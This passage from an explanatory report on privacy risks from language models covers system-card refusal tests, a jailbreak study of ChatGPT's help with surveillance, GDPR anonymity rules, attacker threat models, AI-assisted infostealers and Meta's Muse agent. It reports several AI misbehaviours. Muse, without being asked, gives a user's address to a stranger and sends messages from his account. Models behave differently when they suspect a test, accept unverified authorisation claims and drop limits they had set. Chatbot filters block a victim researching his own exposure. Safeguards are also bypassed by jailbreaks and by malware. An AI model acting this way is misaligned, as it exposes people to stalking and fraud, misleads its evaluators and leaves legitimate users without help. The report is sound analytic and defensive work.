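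Anthropic tests refusals with single requests and with longer conversations. The single requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. A grader decides whether each response to a harmful request helped with the harm. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of the harmful requests through the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model. It did so for 99.5% on the company's website, where the model also receives standing safety instructions (a system prompt). Both figures are averages across all the policy areas, from drugs to targeted violence, so they don't measure how often the model refuses requests to find someone.

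The multi-turn conversation tests are more relevant to these risks because they include a category for tracking and surveillance. Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user, including the user's goal and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm over several turns. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

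Mythos 5.1 did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Its system card charts the rates but does not discuss their size. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model had also regressed in the category compared with Opus 5. Results from before June are hard to compare with these because Anthropic updated the category's test suite that month for the release of Claude Sonnet 5.

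Some of this could be noise. In the two other areas where the Mythos 5.1 card gives multi-turn results as numbers, child safety and self-harm, the margins of error without a system prompt range from 3 to 14 percentage points. With margins like these, a small drop in one category would mean little, but the scores fell in the same category for two releases in a row, which is somewhat better evidence of a real change.

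Anthropic ran these tests without the extra monitoring it applies to deployed models, and it reports that this monitoring and the website's system prompt both reduced the problem. However, the system prompt helped most with self-harm, child safety and biological weapons. Someone building an agent to investigate people would also probably use the API, where the developer controls the system prompt. The stronger safeguards that separate the public Fable 5.2 from the restricted Mythos 5.2 would not obviously help either, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as covering cybersecurity and biology.

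A second suite, Anthropic's new test of influence operations, touches on the same risk. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and the harms it covers include profiling dissidents and activists. The simulated user starts with work that looks ordinary, such as sorting posts or structuring data, and gradually reveals its purpose. Partial help counts as a failure. This is a sensible way to test for surveillance, which can easily be split into routine office tasks. But if only one scenario involves profiling, only ten conversations test for it, and the score for the whole suite doesn't show their results separately.

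The reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes abandoned a limit it had already set. In a separate audit, it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This weakness is a particular problem for requests to find people, because a man looking for the ex-wife who fled from him can claim to be a process server or a long-lost cousin, and his request looks the same as an honest one. Refusing all such requests would also turn away genealogists and people looking for old friends. Anthropic therefore tests for unnecessary refusals too, and Fable 5.1, accessed through the API, refused none of the benign requests in the single-request test.

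It is even harder to judge how an agent would respond to requests to investigate a person. Anthropic tests whether its models refuse malicious tasks while they write code or operate a computer. Opus 5.5 refused these tasks least often of the models compared, again without the production safeguards. The result covers malicious tasks in general, so it doesn't show how often the model would refuse to investigate a person.

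Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites a figure from the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated behavioural audit, and in 43% of the transcripts a judge model concluded that the tested model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The audit is separate from the surveillance conversations, but a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look more cautious in them than it is with customers.

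### An outside test of ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, an independent study published in October, Hussain (2026) tested how ChatGPT answers surveillance requests. Hussain sent 110 prompts through the public website while logged out, starting a new session for each. Half were plain requests, and the other half used known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A human annotator read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help with the surveillance task, whether it mentioned law or ethics, and whether it suggested a less intrusive alternative.

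ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones (73%). The table combines the two groups.

| What the prompts asked for | Prompts | Answers with substantive guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that combine several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 11 |
| Physical surveillance, such as camera networks | 15 | 12 |
| Profiling, locating or unmasking individuals | 17 | 12 |
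| Inferring private traits, such as health or immigration status | 16 | 11 |
| Code for monitoring tools | 17 | 11 |
| Automated monitoring | 15 | 8 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 |

The third and fourth rows are the closest to reidentification and attribute inference, and ChatGPT helped with 23 of the 33 prompts in those rows. Of the 40 adversarial prompts that succeeded, 35 produced answers that neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested an alternative.

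Hussain states explicitly that these percentages don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps people who ask for such things. The adversarial half of the prompts drew on approaches that had succeeded in a pilot of twenty prompts. The plain and adversarial prompts also describe different scenarios, so the gap between 60% and 73% doesn't measure how much the adversarial techniques added. Each prompt had only one scored attempt in the main comparison, although a chatbot can refuse a request and grant it a minute later.

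OpenAI's website did not show which model version was answering the queries, which ran from March to May 2026. The results may no longer describe how ChatGPT behaves.

The labels seem fairly reliable for the work of a single annotator. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, each labelled the same answers under two sets of instructions, and agreed with the annotator on 84.5% to 95.5% of them. Claude had also helped write the prompts, but GPT-5 had not. A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as harmful. Some prompts asked for things that have ordinary uses, such as a face recognition system for many cameras, so answering them is not clearly a failure. Hussain included these prompts on purpose, because real surveillance projects involve similar requests. An earlier benchmark, SocialHarmBench, has 585 prompts and a category for surveillance, but leaves out any request that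 could be benign.

Nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked. Hussain accepts that much of it is probably already scattered across manuals and forums, and the study did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search. The concern is that a chatbot gathers this material and adapts it to the user's situation, which is plausible. The same argument about aggregation applies to facts about people. But the study tested whether a chatbot would explain surveillance and did not test whether it could find anyone.

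A few answers contained a refusal followed by code for a narrower version of the task. The automatic classifiers used in other benchmarks did not rate these answers as harmful, so a laboratory that counts refusals with software could miss them.

The external tests that laboratories commission focus on risks other than privacy. The Mythos 5.1 card has headings for external tests of AI research ability, cybersecurity and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. In the cybersecurity tests, two firms sent Fable 5.1 more than 13,000 requests, over a hundred times the number of prompts used in the ChatGPT study.

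### Which routes the published tests cover

The table matches these tests to the five routes to a person's identity. "Not reported" means the document describes no separate test for that route.

| Route | Google's Gemma reports | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card | Hussain's test of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Memorisation rate, with a personal data check for Gemma 3 | Not reported | Outside its scope |
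| Membership inference | No attack reported; VaultGemma has a formal limit | Not reported | Outside its scope |
| Authorship attribution | Not reported | Not reported | Outside its scope |
| Matching accounts | Not reported | No separate result; may fall under tracking and surveillance | Willingness to explain how to unmask an account |
| Web investigation | Not reported | Willingness to help with tracking and surveillance | Willingness to explain how to profile or locate someone |

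A laboratory may have run a test that its system card doesn't mention. It has a reason to withhold some results, since a high score for identifying anonymous people would also draw stalkers to the model. Other results are reported only as part of a larger category. Whether a test was never run, withheld or combined with others, outsiders have no separate result to check.

The two rows about matching and investigation contain only tests of willingness. The laboratories measure the underlying skill under another name. The capabilities chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card has a section on agentic search, which tests how well the model finds information with search tools. For success rates at finding people, we have to rely on the academic experiments with forum users and consenting volunteers.

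A laboratory could easily test authorship attribution by giving a new model recent unsigned texts with known authors and counting how many it names correctly, as Desai and colleagues did from outside. Membership inference is harder to test, but a developer is far better placed than anyone else to do it well, because it knows what is in the corpus, can hold back a random part of it, and can train the reference models that the strongest attacks need. Outsiders have to guess what the corpus contains, which is why several published attacks were tested on faulty data.

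### When European law treats a model as anonymous

European regulators care about these tests because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person but not to anonymous information. Unless a model's weights count as anonymous, a company needs a legal basis to keep, share or run the model, and the people concerned may have rights over what the weights contain.

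The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It decided that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. For a model to qualify, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
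- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

An assessment of whether a model is anonymous has to consider, in the GDPR's words, "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, taking into account the cost, time and available technology. The form of release also matters, because a model that a few employees can query on a company's own network faces fewer realistic attacks than one whose weights anyone can download and train further. Models built to provide information about the people in their training data cannot qualify as anonymous.

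The Board lists the kinds of evidence that an authority may ask for. These include how the developer chose its sources, filtered the data and trained the model. Using differential privacy would count in the developer's favour. The authority may also ask for evidence of testing against current attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference, regurgitation of training data and attempts to reconstruct it. The developer has to document all this. If the authority can't confirm the claim from the documents, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance.

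By that list, the public evidence for most models is thin. A memorisation rate measures regurgitation and a description of the filters covers design, but neither covers membership inference. A refusal rate is weak evidence for anonymity, because the standard is what someone can obtain with reasonable effort. Training a model to refuse can hide memorised text without erasing it, as the extraction attack on ChatGPT showed. VaultGemma comes closest, with a formal guarantee and a test that detected no memorisation, but its guarantee covers single sequences and weakens quickly for a person who appears in many.

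The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and it is not obvious whether one should measure the risk to each person or the number of people exposed. If a corpus contains the contact details of 100 million people and a model will reveal them for one person in a million, the risk to each person is tiny, but the model exposes 100 people. A memorisation rate measures neither, because it counts passages, and some people appear in thousands of passages while others appear in one.

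The GDPR also protects public figures, so even a politician's birthplace is personal data. A chatbot model that answers questions about well-known people from its training therefore seems bound to fail the second condition, however well it protects private phone numbers. The same applies to a model that can name the author of an unsigned review from what it has learned about that person's writing. In July 2024, before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights do not store personal data in the legal sense, and that the law should focus on the inputs and outputs of the system built around the model. The Board did not accept this as a general rule and instead requires a case-by-case assessment.

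In the Board's view, if a company trains a model on personal data unlawfully and then makes the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not make later use of the model unlawful. The GDPR still applies to any personal data the model handles in use, such as a customer's messages or the web pages an agent reads. A model whose weights pass the anonymity test could therefore still help someone compile a dossier, which the law would deal with separately.

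A later ruling changed the legal context of the opinion, although it didn't deal with AI models. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy under codes instead of names. The court held that such data is not necessarily personal for everyone who holds it, because this depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data. After the ruling, a company could argue more confidently that a model is anonymous in its own hands, even if a better-equipped attacker could extract something from it. The argument would be most useful to a company that can't query the model freely or has nothing to compare its answers with. It would help the developer less, because the developer has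 both the weights and the training corpus and can test one against the other.

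## Which attackers and harms are realistic

The test in European law is what means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, which depends on who is trying. Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model. For privacy risks from language models, the threat model needs four parts: the attacker's goal, the information they already have, their access to a model, and how many mistakes they can tolerate.

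In Chen and colleagues' threat model for their profiling agent, the attacker is an informed stranger who knows the target's full name and affiliation and can use search engines and language models. The attacker succeeds by finding many different accurate facts, ideally sensitive ones. Possible motives include harassment, fraud and recruitment, since headhunters might screen candidates in the same way.

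Two attackers with the same facts may need very different levels of accuracy. A fraudster who calls a wrong number loses a minute, while an employer that dismisses the wrong person may lose a lawsuit. How much error an attacker can tolerate also depends on how easily they can check an answer. Someone who can test passwords by logging in doesn't need most of them to be right.

### Five attackers compared

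| Attacker and goal | Already holds | Access to a model | Tolerance for error | Cheapest route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker looking for one person | Name, photographs, shared history | Ordinary chatbot or agent | High if checking is easy | Web investigation | The person's new details may not be online |
| Criminal group seeking money from many victims | Stolen or leaked files | Paid or open models | High | None needed, because the files name their owners | Turning data into money |
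| Employer looking for the author of a text | Staff list, writing samples, computer logs | Paid or open models | Low, if it has to justify its decision | Authorship attribution from a list | The author may not be on the list |
| State trying to identify or track people | Official records and legal powers | Any, including its own models | Depends on oversight | Often none needed, because it can order a company to identify a user | Law, and companies abroad |
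| Stranger with no target | Nothing | Chatbot queries | High | Extraction | No control over whose data comes out |

A stalker often knows things that are not online. A former partner may remember an old injury or the week of a family funeral, and could use either detail to link a pseudonymous account to the target when an outsider could not. Extracting memorised training data is nearly useless for finding someone who has fled, because their new address is probably more recent than the data. An agent can find the address only if a relative or employer has posted it online or it appears in an online public register. If the agent suggests three possible addresses, the stalker can visit all three, which also endangers anyone living at the wrong ones.

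A criminal group doesn't care who its victims are, so it can concentrate on people who are cheap to profile and likely to pay. If one in 200 people it profiles loses $1,000 to a scam, each profile brings in $5 on average. That would cover an agent that costs under $3 per person, but not a $70 investigation. Using stolen files may be even cheaper because they usually contain the victim's name, so the group can skip reidentification and use a model to decide whom to target first.

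An employer trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint has a much easier problem than someone searching the whole web. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes 33 bits of information, while singling out one of 200 employees takes 7.6. The employer can also give the model samples of each employee's writing, so an author the model never encountered in training is easier to identify than in a test without a list of candidates. The method fails if a former employee or an outsider wrote the complaint. For a leaked document, a record of who opened the file may identify the source faster than analysing the writing style.

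*ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) describes a leaked memo from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in which an official told employees that new AI technology would protect them. Some people worry that the agency could use the technology to find whistleblowers. An employer could plausibly do this, but the worry is not evidence that ICE has done it.

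States have the least need of a language model to identify people, because they can often order a platform to hand over an account holder's details. Court orders can also cover what people tell a chatbot. *Position* cites a 2025 US order that required OpenAI to preserve customers' conversations, including deleted ones. Officials can identify people by face recognition too. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that ICE and US border officers have used it on people in the street to check their citizenship. A language model would help a state most when the state has more text than its officials can read, or when a foreign platform ignores its orders.

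A stranger with no particular target can only collect whatever a model happens to output. That may include real contact details, as it did with ChatGPT, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies in AI, notes that language models also state falsehoods. The stranger would have to check that a name and phone number belong together, and even a correct match would identify someone they weren't looking for.

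Passwords are different because they are valuable no matter whose they are. *Position* cites a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. But anyone can download that archive and search it, which is cheaper than querying a model and produces no invented passwords. Extraction therefore makes most sense for a stranger when the model was trained on data they can't get elsewhere, such as a company's internal emails.

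### Thieves who use models to sort their victims

The best-documented criminal use of models for profiling starts from stolen data. An infostealer is a malicious program that copies passwords and other valuable data from an infected computer. In *Appraisal by AI*, Fetterman (2026) analyses one called VOLTA for Talos, Cisco's security research group. VOLTA takes browser passwords, payment card details, cryptocurrency wallets and the tokens that keep a user logged in to websites.

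The program then builds a file on the computer's owner, with details such as their home address, employer and probable year of birth. To fill gaps, it uses the stolen logins to search the victim's email for purchase receipts that confirm the address, and it collects their food delivery history. Finally, it can send the file to a commercial language model, which assesses the victim and ranks their assets by how profitable they would be to steal. The program's designers expected some models to refuse and built in a way around this.

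Here the model aggregates information, reading through thousands of stolen files to find the few worth pursuing, a job a person would otherwise do. It doesn't break into the computer or search the web, and the thief usually already knows who the victim is. Using the model is optional, so someone whose computer VOLTA has infected would lose their passwords even without it.

In July, Maundrill (2026), in *New Dolphin X Stealer Employs AI Profiling to Prioritize Targets*, reported on another infostealer that, like VOLTA, uses AI to sort and rank victims. In November, Markovic (2026), in *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners*, described a criminal marketplace where buyers can search stolen data by the victim's job, employer and level of access. The marketplace is more telling because somebody evidently thinks buyers will want AI-written profiles.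 Analysing a program or a marketplace shows what criminals have built, but not how many people lost money because of it.

AI companies' reports on misuse cover a broader range of activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers increasingly used AI and became more productive at reconnaissance (gathering information before an attack), social engineering (tricking people into giving something away) and writing malware. Reconnaissance can involve compiling facts about an employee, but also mapping a company's network, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how attackers profile individuals.

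Most of the defences covered so far would not protect VOLTA's victims, because the stolen files were never in a training corpus and most were never on the public web. Better computer security would help, as would models that reliably refuse to appraise a robbery victim.

### What happened with Meta's agent

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book trips and shop for its user. Reports in the following weeks described several distinct privacy problems.

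*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports an actual harm. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without telling him, the agent agreed a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, it sent a message from Robb's account saying that Robb was there. Robb and the buyer later made up, and Meta contacted Robb about what had gone wrong.

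This was a failure of discretion and involved no reidentification, because Muse had the address from working for Robb. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that Muse was exposing users' chat logs to the public, which also involved no reidentification. Both cases are good reasons to be careful about what one tells an agent, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find a stranger.

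Antipov reports that journalists at the news outlet Hunterbrook tested Muse for two days by asking it to find people who belonged to particular groups. These included undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, Iranian dissidents and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in US states that ban them. Each request produced between 10 and 100 accounts. For some, Muse also found a full name or an employer by searching the web.

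The journalists also tried Muse on pseudonymous accounts. It linked several of them to a single owner, and in another case it named a person whom news reports had left anonymous for fear of persecution. Muse sometimes refused to compile a list, but the journalists could get around this. Meta's rules prohibit using its AI to violate people's privacy or conduct surveillance.

The people asking were journalists, so this is evidence only of capability. We also can't tell from the number of accounts how many were correctly chosen, since someone who writes about abortion law for a living may look much like someone who has ordered abortion pills.

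Still, Muse began with a fact and searched for people who matched it, whereas the agents that researchers tested began with a particular person or account. A harasser with no particular victim in mind can therefore ask for a whole category of people instead of relying on whatever a model produces at random. Muse is unusually well placed to answer such requests because it can search posts on Meta's own platforms. According to Antipov, outside assistants have nothing comparable.

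People who have never used Muse may also end up in its records. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays a *WIRED* report that the agent has internal instructions to keep a page on each of the user's contacts and update it every hour. The pages cover relationships and personal history. Muse's main safeguards protect its user's data, so they offer little protection to a cousin or colleague who appears in those records.

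The clearest reported case of harm from reidentification itself is still that of the adult film performer whose legal name and address Grok gave out. Documented cases are scarce compared with experiments showing that such harm is possible. That may be because attacks are rare, but victims also have little way of knowing that a stalker used a language model.

### What models add to existing tools

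People could find and expose each other long before language models. Doxxing means publishing someone's personal information to harass or intimidate them, and *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, an EFF guide (Barnett, 2026), notes that doxxers can often use legal and accessible means. A model increases the risk only if it lets someone do more than they could with those means, or lets more people dox others.

Data brokers, which compile and sell records about people, are the closest alternative to an agent for a simple address search. If a broker lists someone's current address under their name, using an agent saves very little effort. The agent may even get the address from the same source, since the one built by Paleka and colleagues could query commercial databases. But brokers' records are organised by name, phone number or address, so they are not much use to someone who has only a year of posts by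 an unnamed forum user.

Face search works from a photograph, which may be all that a stranger on a train has of someone. A language model that reads text can't replace face search, but it can add to it. Once face search has supplied a name, an agent can compile other details about the person. Clearview has tested an early version of this combination, a tool that adds possible addresses and employers to a match.

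Private investigators are the best comparison for an agent that compiles a full dossier on someone. The study by Paleka and colleagues suggests that an agent can match or beat investigators who already use paid databases and AI services, for a fraction of what they charge.

How much a lower price matters depends on the attacker. A rough measure of harm is

people harmed = people investigated × chance that an investigation succeeds × chance that the attacker then acts

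With an LLM agent, a criminal group or an institution can investigate many more people for the same money. A stalker has only one target, and an investigator's fee of a few hundred dollars probably won't deter someone obsessed. An agent offers a stalker secrecy, because a human investigator may ask why the client wants the address and can later tell the police who ordered the search.

Skill matters as well as money. Antipov reported in August on new tools that connect leaked data, accounts, addresses and locations, so that someone who knows nothing about OSINT can start a search from a name. This is most worrying when a crowd turns on someone. If only one person in a thousand can find a home address, a mob of 5,000 contains five who can. If the tools let anyone do it, all 5,000 can, and appealing to a few skilled people will no longer stop them. But the whole crowd can use an address once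 one person publishes it, so the added risk is largest for targets whom those five would not have bothered to look up.

The added risk is therefore small for someone whose address is already for sale, and larger for people whom older tools are bad at exposing. These include owners of pseudonymous accounts with long histories, people who share a trait but had never been listed together, and people whom it was never worth paying an investigator to look into.

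### Whether research has the right priorities

*Position* argues that privacy research has its priorities wrong. Of the 1,322 papers it classified from leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and security between 2016 and 2025, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data. Another 43.6% addressed direct exposure of users' conversations, mostly with techniques such as decentralised training. Inference, aggregation and leaks by agents together accounted for less than 8%.

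The best argument on this side is that inference and aggregation work on anyone who leaves enough traces, whether or not a model ever trained on those traces. Extraction mostly threatens people whose details recur in a training corpus, and an attacker needs the right context to reach any one of them. Removing every memorised phone number from a model would not make it worse at inferring personal details from a stranger's posts. Chen and colleagues make a similar point when they criticise research that assumes the threat ends once a model has unlearned the data.

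*Position* calls word-for-word memorisation of pretraining data "overrated" as a threat, particularly for text that occurs fewer than four times. This fits the evidence for the average passage, though Pythia did memorise some rare texts. The count of papers is weaker support, because a survey that starts in 2016 includes years when there were no agents to study that could search the web and compile a profile. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much work a problem still needs. Memorisation is easy to write papers about because it can be measured exactly and has well-defined defences. If extraction now poses little danger, that is partly because developers deduplicated their corpora in response to such papers.

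The main argument for continuing to study memorisation is that nobody can take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them. People can delete a post they regret, and an agent that searches next week may not find it, but they can't remove their phone number from copies of an open model on other people's computers. Anyone with a copy can query it for years, with no company monitoring them and no limit on attempts.

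Attacks also improve while the weights stay the same. Researchers confirmed far more memorised text in GPT-2 in 2023 than in 2020, although the model had not changed, because they had a better way to check. Later attacks may therefore find memorised text in a model even if a developer's tests with today's attacks find none. This is a strong reason to study memorisation before release, when the developer can still retrain the model or withhold it.

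Exposure can be permanent even when it doesn't come from a model's weights. Chen and colleagues found that deleted posts can still appear in AI search results, and a name that has been linked to a pseudonym can't be unlinked. The argument about weights is also weaker for a model that outsiders can only query, since its developer can withdraw it or block some of its answers.

So when models train on public web text, the case for more work on inference and aggregation is stronger than the case for more work on memorisation. Four of the five attackers above have an easier option than extraction, and the fifth doesn't know whose data will come out. The case for studying memorisation is much stronger when the training data is private. *Position* itself accepts that fine-tuning and later training carry real risks of memorisation. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on patients' messages and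 publish the weights, which it could not then recall.

### Harm from a wrong match

A wrong reidentification harms the person named, even though studies usually count it as a failed attack, which makes it look good for privacy. If an agent attributes a forum user's confession of theft to an unrelated man with the same job and home town, the forum user stays hidden, but the man is wrongly linked to the theft.

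People can't protect themselves from a false match by being careful. Someone who has never had a forum account can still fit the description of a forum user. Posting less might even make things worse, because it leaves less material online to contradict the match. Differential privacy and deduplication don't help either, because the error comes from reasoning about evidence, not from memorised data about the person.

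An attacker's tolerance for error is also a poor guide to the harm errors do, because other people suffer most of it. A criminal group that overestimates a victim's savings wastes some effort, while the victim may face threats over money they don't have. If a harasser asks for the accounts of 100 undocumented immigrants and 90 are correct, the harasser may consider the list excellent, but the ten people wrongly listed could receive threats or a visit from the authorities.

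A short list of suspects can make a weak match look convincing. Suppose an employer compares an anonymous letter with the writing of its 200 employees, all equally likely to have written it. The letter's style is 50 times as likely if one particular employee wrote it as if someone else did. The chance that this employee is the author is still only 50 / (50 + 199), or about 20%, and it is lower if the author might also be an outsider. An employer that has already decided the author must be on the list will probably look no further than the best match.

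Wrong matches are also hard to correct. The accused employee has to prove that they did not write something, and the real author has good reason to keep quiet. A job applicant rejected because of a false dossier may never learn that it exists. When an AI agent acts alone, it is even harder to find someone to complain to. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, written by the man who was attacked, describes the agent as untraceable, with no way to hold it to account.

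He also asked several chatbots to research his situation, but their safety filters often ended the conversation. Refusals meant to protect people from being investigated can therefore prevent victims from finding out what others might read about them. Chen and colleagues think people in this position can at least hope to learn what is exposed, where it came from and how serious it is. Developers could allow this by letting users investigate themselves, but they would first need a reliable way to verify their identity.
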